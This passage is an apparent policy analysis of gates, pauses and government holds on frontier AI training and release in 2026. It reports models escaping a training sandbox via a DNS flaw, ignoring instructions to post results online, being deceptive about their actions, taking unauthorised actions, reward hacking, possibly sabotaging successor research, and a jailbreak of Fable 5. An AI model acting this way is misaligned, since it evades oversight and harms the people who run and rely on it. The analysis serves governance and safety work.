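One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it accounts for gains in pretraining efficiency. If a company finds a more efficient method, its model reaches a perplexity threshold after fewer operations, so the gate comes earlier in the run. For this reason, a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

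Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity as a measure. Companies train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Letting a model reason in writing before it answers greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor that nobody knows. Near that floor, a small improvement may bring a large jump in ability.

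The first problem is serious because only 0.06 separates the model that produced new mathematics from the top of the range where Pachocki expects further surprises. If using different test data made two companies' scores differ by that much, one company could be past the limit and the other well short of it, even if their models were equally capable.

Reasoning may be a bigger problem for a perplexity threshold. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI made its models much better at reasoning, mostly through training after pretraining. A perplexity threshold would have captured very little of this improvement. It would also give a developer close to the limit a reason to stop pretraining and switch to reinforcement learning.

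Pachocki proposed the limits without specifying the milestone a company would have to reach, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, perplexity is more useful for deciding when to run other tests than for deciding whether a model is safe.

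### When the model begins to act

In much of RL, the model goes beyond predicting text to writing and running code and using other software, so it can do damage during training. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited an error in the company's settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet from a supposedly isolated system. According to OpenAI, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, its monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

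A gate just before RL is well placed because reviewers can test the pretrained model and use copies of it to attack the isolated system before the run begins. But they cannot know what habits the model will learn during RL. It may learn to exploit flaws in its training tasks, which is called reward hacking, because cheating earns the same reward as solving them.

A developer could easily blur the start of reinforcement learning by mixing it into pretraining, or by beginning with a small trial and gradually enlarging it. Pachocki acknowledges that new methods can blur the distinction between phases. A rule could instead require approval before a model is first allowed to run code or use a network, and again before each large increase in the scale of training.

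### A safety case for a model that is still changing

On 28 September, eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI published guidelines for its own gate at this point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

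The guidelines cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
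3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time during the run, training pauses automatically.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

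In the fourth step, an alert triggers a hold point, and the fifth step provides for a supplementary review. OpenAI said it was still implementing the guidelines. They apply only to RL and do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

A safety case for training has to prove different things from one for deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deploying a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training. An engineer writing a safety case for a reactor can describe the finished machine, but reinforcement learning changes the model that the case is about. The argument must therefore rely heavily on containment and on stated limits at which training will stop.

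Giving three executives a veto each may be a weaker check than it sounds, because all three work for the same company, see the same documents and face the same competitors. If each had an independent one in two chance of stopping a flawed run, one flawed run in eight would get past all three. If they relied on the same evidence and always reached the same judgement, as the two hydrologists did when they both missed flaws in the rock, half would. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management.

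The written dissent could help with this if its author feels free to be blunt. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but fear among staff would weaken the dissents whatever the reason for the dismissals.

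### First use inside the company

When employees start using a model for practical work, they see how it behaves on long, messy tasks that tests imitate poorly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored access for limited use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in one case the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, found a way onto the internet and posted them publicly.

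By this stage, the company has also put its own code and systems at risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in isolated systems, internal use, and release to customers. It says a model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident that the model will behave as intended. Once employees use the model, the company relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding software.

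This is OpenAI's description of its own process. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, "may" review the decisions, which leaves some discretion over which ones it reviews.

A developer could avoid an internal-use gate by describing employees' work as testing. Existing rules leave room for this. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the European and Californian laws, applies to models it has released and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter for the most dangerous models, requiring safeguards during development for any model that reaches the company's "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

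### Building the next model

Internal use carries an additional risk when the model helps to build its successor. Transformer describes how a model could quietly sabotage experiments, for instance by changing a few numbers or steering researchers towards dead ends. The damage might pass into later models before anyone noticed. Reviewers at this point can draw on the model's record in other internal work, but that record may cover only a few days.

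Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model works on its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards laws he proposes. A fixed wait is easy to check, but its value depends on what the company does with the time. Fourteen days of testing could reveal frequent misbehaviour but might well miss a model that sabotaged one task in 10,000.

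The boundary is also hard to define. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code in June 2026. An engineer who asks a new model to fix an ordinary program may be improving software that the next training run will use. A workable rule would probably have to name the systems it covers, such as the code that runs training or grades the model's answers, and require a record of which models change them.

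### Release

By the time of release, the company has the results of its tests and of weeks or months of internal use. It has also spent nearly all of the training budget and already taken most of the risks that arise inside the company. A release gate protects customers and the public from a finished model, but it comes too late to prevent the model from escaping during reinforcement learning.

A gate at the end of training can still stop a bad model. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and sometimes took actions that the user had not authorised. OpenAI hopes to put the same pretrained model through further RL. Because it could go back to an earlier checkpoint and redo only part of the work, a refusal at the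 last gate cost it much less than the owners of the Shoreham nuclear plant lost.

A developer can avoid a release gate by offering a "preview" to selected customers, or by keeping the model private and selling only its outputs. A gate matters most before a developer publishes the weights, because the developer cannot take them back.

### What the companies halted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 without a government order. The table relies on the companies' own statements, as reported by InfoCom, Help Net Security (*OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026) and IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*).

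| Company and date | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | An attack by its agents on the company Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 19 August | To test its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour |
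| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | The DNS incident of 20 September |
| Anthropic, reported on 1 December | Pretraining of new frontier models | Six weeks | A decision made independently of any safety incident |

The August halt was partial, since OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations while it strengthened its systems. Other work that could run code stayed on hold until engineers had moved it to safer systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimates adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. After the September incident, it described a "control room" that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop models in its research systems from producing further output.

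These episodes are good evidence that a company can pause frontier training for weeks and then resume it, but much weaker evidence that the pauses made the models safer. OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were good enough to restart, and nobody outside the company has published a comparison of the risk before and after the pauses. The August pause did not prevent the September incident, although the new monitoring may have helped OpenAI catch it quickly.

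OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It has not published a figure for the cost.

### What a halt costs

In an invented example, a regulator adds three 14-day hold points to the 100-day run on 100,000 chips: one halfway through pretraining, one before RL and one before internal use. The example assumes that an hour on one chip costs 2 dollars, a round number rather than a current market price.

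The cluster then costs 4.8 million dollars a day, and the run costs 480 million. A 14-day halt leaves 67 million dollars' worth of computing idle, and three halts leave about 202 million idle, or 42 percent of the run's cost. A higher price per chip-hour would raise these amounts but not the percentage.

However, few companies would let the chips sit idle. They could use them to answer customers' questions, run smaller experiments or test the model under review. If that work is worth 70 percent of what the chips cost, each halt wastes about 20 million dollars instead of 67 million. A company can arrange this work more easily if the halt is planned. A halt that covers all of its most capable models, as OpenAI's did in September, leaves less other work for the chips to do.

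During pretraining, the company may not need to stop, because reviewers can test a checkpoint while training continues. The company loses the intervening work only if the checkpoint fails. If one checkpoint in ten fails and the company has to discard all 14 days of work, the average loss is 6.7 million dollars. That risk is reasonable while the model only predicts text, but much less so in RL, when the model could do harm during those 14 days. Of the three hold points, the one halfway through pretraining could therefore become a test that runs alongside training, while the one before RL should require the company to stop.

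Lost lead time may cost as much as idle chips. Suppose the company expects its new model to stay ahead of rivals for 90 days and earn an extra $5 million a day during that time. A 14-day halt then costs $70 million in lost income, and three such halts use up 42 of the 90 days and cost $210 million. If every rival has to make the same halts, the company keeps its lead and earns most of the money later. Customers would still have to wait for the better model, which some might have used for medical research or to find security flaws.

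One halt costs about 137 million dollars when idle chips and the lost lead are counted in full. If one run in 20 has a serious flaw and the review catches half of those flaws, then by the formula from the dam example, the halt is worthwhile when such a flaw would cost more than about 5.5 billion dollars. This calculation leaves out sound runs that the reviewer wrongly stops. The threshold falls to about 800 million dollars if other work fills most of the idle time and rivals make the same stops.

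## Government holds on AI models so far

The AI companies themselves chose the halts described so far. But in June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its newest public model offline for 19 days, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit another model to selected customers, which OpenAI did for 13 days.

A company can plan for a review if it knows what standard it must meet and when the decision is due. It can learn what to fix from written reasons, and an appeal lets someone else correct a mistake. The table compares the American measures and the European Union's powers, which took effect in August, on these four points.

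| Measure | Public standard | Deadline | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the June order | No, the threshold is classified | Up to 30 days | Not required | None |
| Commerce's directive to Anthropic | No | None, "until further notice" | Legal provisions only | A licence application or a lawsuit |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | No | None announced | None published | None |
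| EU powers over general-purpose models | Partly, in the AI Act | Set in each request | Yes | EU courts |
| White House accord | Companies write their own | Dates for setting up controls | Does not apply | Does not apply |

### The June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a review of advanced models. The agencies were to develop a classified method for measuring a model's cybersecurity capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were "covered frontier models".

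The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together.

According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared an earlier version of the plan to an "FDA for AI". By its own terms, the final order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May because of worries about American competitiveness, and that the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

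The result resembles the 30-day rule for a first drug trial, except that the order gives reviewers no power to impose a hold. If they found a serious problem on day 29, they could only ask the developer to wait. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department found a way to impose a hold under a different law.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

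Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of these safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

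Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Because the company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The letter was not public until Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

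This was a supplementary review, since Anthropic had already released the models and new information had appeared. People disagree about how much that information should have worried officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the Amazon report was poor evidence that Fable was more dangerous than models already on sale, but better evidence that users could get past Fable's safeguards. Officials could reasonably fear that one narrow jailbreak would lead to a broader one. Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

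The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's model-testing unit. He also said there had been no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve this kind of letter.

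Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's own summary of CAISI's view, and the company has an obvious interest in it. CAISI could settle the question by publishing its results, but the administration had stopped it from publishing model assessments that same month, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

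Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed a list of approved organisations, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos. He reserved the right to change the terms later and to revise the list at any time, so this approval was far from final. On 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day.

The hold led to a redesign, in which Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary programming. If other models do offer attackers the same help, the change added little security while inconveniencing programmers. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks,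 and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more than the classifier because they could let officials raise a problem before the next launch.

Lutnick's public explanation was brief. He wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026). By comparison, when the FDA puts a drug trial on hold, it must give the company a written explanation within 30 days. An emergency can justify acting before the reasons are ready, since a jailbreak can spread in hours, but it does not explain why the government still had not published its reasons after lifting the controls.

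Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials could then cite a common standard, and a company could dispute specific scores. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion.

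### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. If a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, a separate regulation lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department has used these notices, known as "is informed" letters, fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

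Applying export controls to the use of an AI model was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not consider remote use of software an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a person who asks Fable a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But the department's rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from one.

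The directive's scope was also odd, because the military intelligence rule concerns countries such as China and Russia, but the directive applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have it struck down. Anthropic chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer suggests may work faster than litigation. That is probably true, but a company whose main new product is offline can rarely wait for a judge, so the possibility of a lawsuit was a weak check on the decision.

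Restricting access by nationality is also a poor way to control this risk, since an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. The directive blocked all users only because Anthropic could not distinguish them by nationality. The company has since stated in its privacy policy that it may collect citizenship data, so a similar directive might leave American users, including criminals, with full access.

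### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A person familiar with the request said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

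The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, all approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's specialists stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released the model to the public two days later.

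In OpenAI's own tests, the most powerful version could find bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards and more than 700,000 processor-hours of automated attempts to break them. But the company put these safeguards in place before the preview, so they are not evidence that the extra 13 days made the model safer. CAISI's tests could provide that evidence, but CAISI was not allowed to publish them.

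This was still a better form of staged review than the Anthropic suspension. The government acted before customers had begun to rely on the model, and some customers could use it while testing continued. OpenAI could also expect a fairly short delay because it had been showing officials the model for some time. The company still objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems.

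The request had no clear basis in the June order. Agencies still had more than a month to design the voluntary framework, and the 30 days in the order were for government access before a model reached trusted partners. OpenAI had already given the model to its partners and was waiting to release it generally, and the order sets no deadline for that step.

### A framework the public cannot read

Officials presented the framework to several large companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but the public was not told which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, listed unanswered questions about it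 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

There is a good reason to keep some of the framework secret, because a detailed test of hacking ability could show an attacker what to practise, or a developer how to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who decides and how a company can object. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer cannot prepare for a review if only its larger competitors have seen the rules.

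### Licensing without a statute

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although Congress never authorised it. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. The think tank calls the framework voluntary "in name only", because every developer has now seen what happened to Anthropic.

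In July, shortly before the public release of GPT-5.6, a White House official denied that the administration was giving OpenAI any kind of approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. That accurately describes the June order. But when a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's process. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider the chance of losing its product at 90 minutes' notice.

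The security concern behind the policy is real. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Withdrawing a model after its release would not undo a password theft or repair a damaged power grid, so there is a case for letting officials stop a release quickly. The Center for American Progress accepts this and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive discloses the decision and courts can review it. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

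The think tank describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives the best models to one political party before an election. Nothing like that is known to have happened, but there is some reason to worry about unequal treatment, because Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic received an order and OpenAI only a request, but that difference may simply be because Anthropic had already released its model.

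In some ways the arrangement is harder on developers than a licensing law would be. An AI developer that completes the voluntary review still has no final approval, unlike the owner of a licensed reactor. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that without a shared standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that allied countries have learned they can lose access to a model overnight.

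The arrangement may not last in its current form. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

### Europe's published powers

The European Union has put more of its procedure into law. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The 100-day run described earlier would reach the threshold on its third day, so the Commission would hear of it by about day 17. In practice the duty should begin earlier, because companies plan their computing in advance.

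Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It works in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information, giving its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can then require the company to comply with the Act or reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
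4. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The Commission must normally hear the company before deciding against it, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. This process does better than the American ones on every test in the table, but it would probably be slower in an emergency. Some of its standards are vague. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term. It also notes that companies are reluctant to open their models to the Commission's AI Office because it is a regulator.

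By early December 2026, the Commission had held these powers for only four months. That is too short to show how readily it would restrict a model that millions of Europeans use, particularly if the White House supported its American developer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, nine days after an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controlling advanced AI. Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and an independent committee of its board should aim to meet by then.

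One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the September incident well, so the accord could cover training if the companies apply the controls to unreleased models. But the companies write the standards and choose the auditor. An auditor who found a dangerous training run could report it to the board, but because the accord is voluntary, the board could let the run continue.

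### How far these measures reach into training

The two American holds and the June order concern the release of finished models and access to them. Under the order, a developer may ask about a model still under development, but the government cannot require the developer to stop work. The EU learns about large training runs early, but its power to restrict a model applies to the European market. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, so the Commission could know that a run was under way and still have no approval stage at which to stop it.

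The export directive came closest of these measures to interfering with development. For two weeks it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models, including for research. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a company could need a licence whenever foreign staff develop or maintain its AI systems. A government could use that reading to halt a training run, but only by controlling who may work on it. The run could then continue with American staff, even if no one had checked that it was safe.

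## Proposals for government approval of training runs

Neither American nor European law requires a developer to get permission before it trains a frontier model. Two papers describe how a government could require it. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the process that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new aircraft. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes requiring developers to notify the government at first, and to get its approval later.

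Four American proposals followed in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and two other members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, and on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for legislation.

| Proposal | What triggers review | Stages it covers | Who judges | Who can stop the run or model |
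|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Planned compute above a large threshold | Training and deployment | A regulator | The regulator |
| Belfield | Compute, at first 10²⁶ operations | Release, and eventually training | Outside assessors, then a regulator | The regulator |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly | Development and deployment | A new federal department | The department |
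| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | Deployment | The federal government | The federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer's size, then an imminent risk | Release and use | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Amodei's principles | A new frontier model, then capability thresholds | Training, internal use and release | An agency, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The agency |

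### Certifying a model like an aircraft

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer planning a very large run consults the regulator and then applies for a "training authorization". The developer describes the model, gives a timetable and estimates how the model's capabilities will grow during training. The regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place before it lets the run begin.

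During the monitored training run, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. For example, the regulator might require that the model give novices no useful help in making a pathogen, and the developer might plan to compare novices who have the model with novices who don't. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator verifies the results. If the model meets the requirements, it receives a "deployment card", which states how the developer may use it and which safety measures must continue.

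As in drug trials, both sides agree on what counts as success before they see the final results. The capability estimates can also give the regulator a specific reason to hold a run, for example if the developer predicts that its model will solve 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training and the checkpoint solves 60 percent. But the two sides write the requirements after training has started, when the developer has already spent a lot of money and both can see roughly what the model can do. The developer will press for requirements that its model is likely to meet.

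The case for copying the FAA rests on its safety record. *Certified Safe* counts two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, over more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, although it had little to do with how the FAA certifies designs. The domestic count also omits the 346 people who died on the Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019. The FAA certified that aircraft without fully understanding a new flight-control feature, and delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. An AI regulator with fewer experts than the companies it oversees would also be tempted to delegate checks to them.

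The main objection to certification is that nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements. Engineers can specify the load a wing must bear, but they have no accepted test to show that a model will not deceive its users. *Certified Safe* lists this as one of five main challenges, along with secret internal deployment and the weakness of compute as a filter. It recommends that agencies and companies start improving tests and drafting requirements well before any approval law takes effect. That is sensible, but a regulator forced to start before the tests were ready would have to refuse nearly everything or approve models on poor evidence.

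### From notice to permission

Belfield would require less at first: developers would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier run. As the risks grow, they would also have to submit a safety case covering the model's expected capabilities, its security and the plans for testing it, and outside assessors would comment on it. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run would go ahead only if officials were satisfied that the risk was low enough.

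A model needs a second approval for release, and the regulator can first demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Officials could therefore ask for a redesign instead of refusing it outright, an option that made the second dam review worthwhile.

Belfield would enforce all this through access to chips, since only companies that accept oversight could accumulate enough of them for a frontier run. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. The delay would only be a reason to investigate, because the chip might be doing legitimate work and the challenge doesn't reveal what it is computing. If a company used a tenth of its chips for an undeclared run, 50 random challenges would reach at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time.

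The gradual path lets a regulator learn to assess safety cases before it has to refuse any. However, it may never get beyond notification, because each further step needs political support. It also depends on compute remaining the main driver of progress, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it. Recent gains in reasoning have already weakened the assumption about compute, but regulators can still use a compute threshold to decide who has to file.

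The regulator's workload may also be larger than Belfield expected. The paper assumes that a few companies will each do one or two frontier runs a year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Some of these may share a pretraining run, but a regulator would still have to decide whether each needed its own review.

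*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes several options, including separate licences for the data centre, for training and for deployment. Another option is a single deployment licence that depends on how safely the developer trained the model. Developers could then start training without government approval, but a company that had ignored the security rules could not sell the resulting model. Such a licence would do little about a developer that kept its model private, or about a model stolen during training.

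### A pause followed by a licence

The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public.

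Press accounts differ on which approvals a company would need after the pause. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, mentions only federal approval before deployment. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a permit to work on advanced AI at all. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, describes both an authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and a further approval before each model is deployed. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, refers to review processes for both development and deployment.

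The accounts are compatible if the bill requires companies to have a licence to develop models and separate approval to deploy them. On that reading, the bill controls training by licensing the company, not necessarily by approving each run. The licence would let officials examine a company's security and management, but a particular run would not need their approval unless the department's rules added that requirement.

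One difficulty is that the pause has no fixed end. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and a department that had to be "fully staffed" could take longer. A president or Congress could prolong the pause by declining to hire or fund the staff, much as Congress stopped funding the Yucca Mountain repository. Supporters would answer that a deadline lets companies wait out the regulator, and that development should not resume until someone can supervise it. A compromise would be to set a date after which an existing agency could approve runs under interim rules.

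The ban on modification could also make existing models less safe. As The Standard describes it, a company could keep selling a public model but could not retrain it to fix a newly discovered weakness. An exception for safety repairs would solve this, though someone would have to check that a repair did not add new capabilities.

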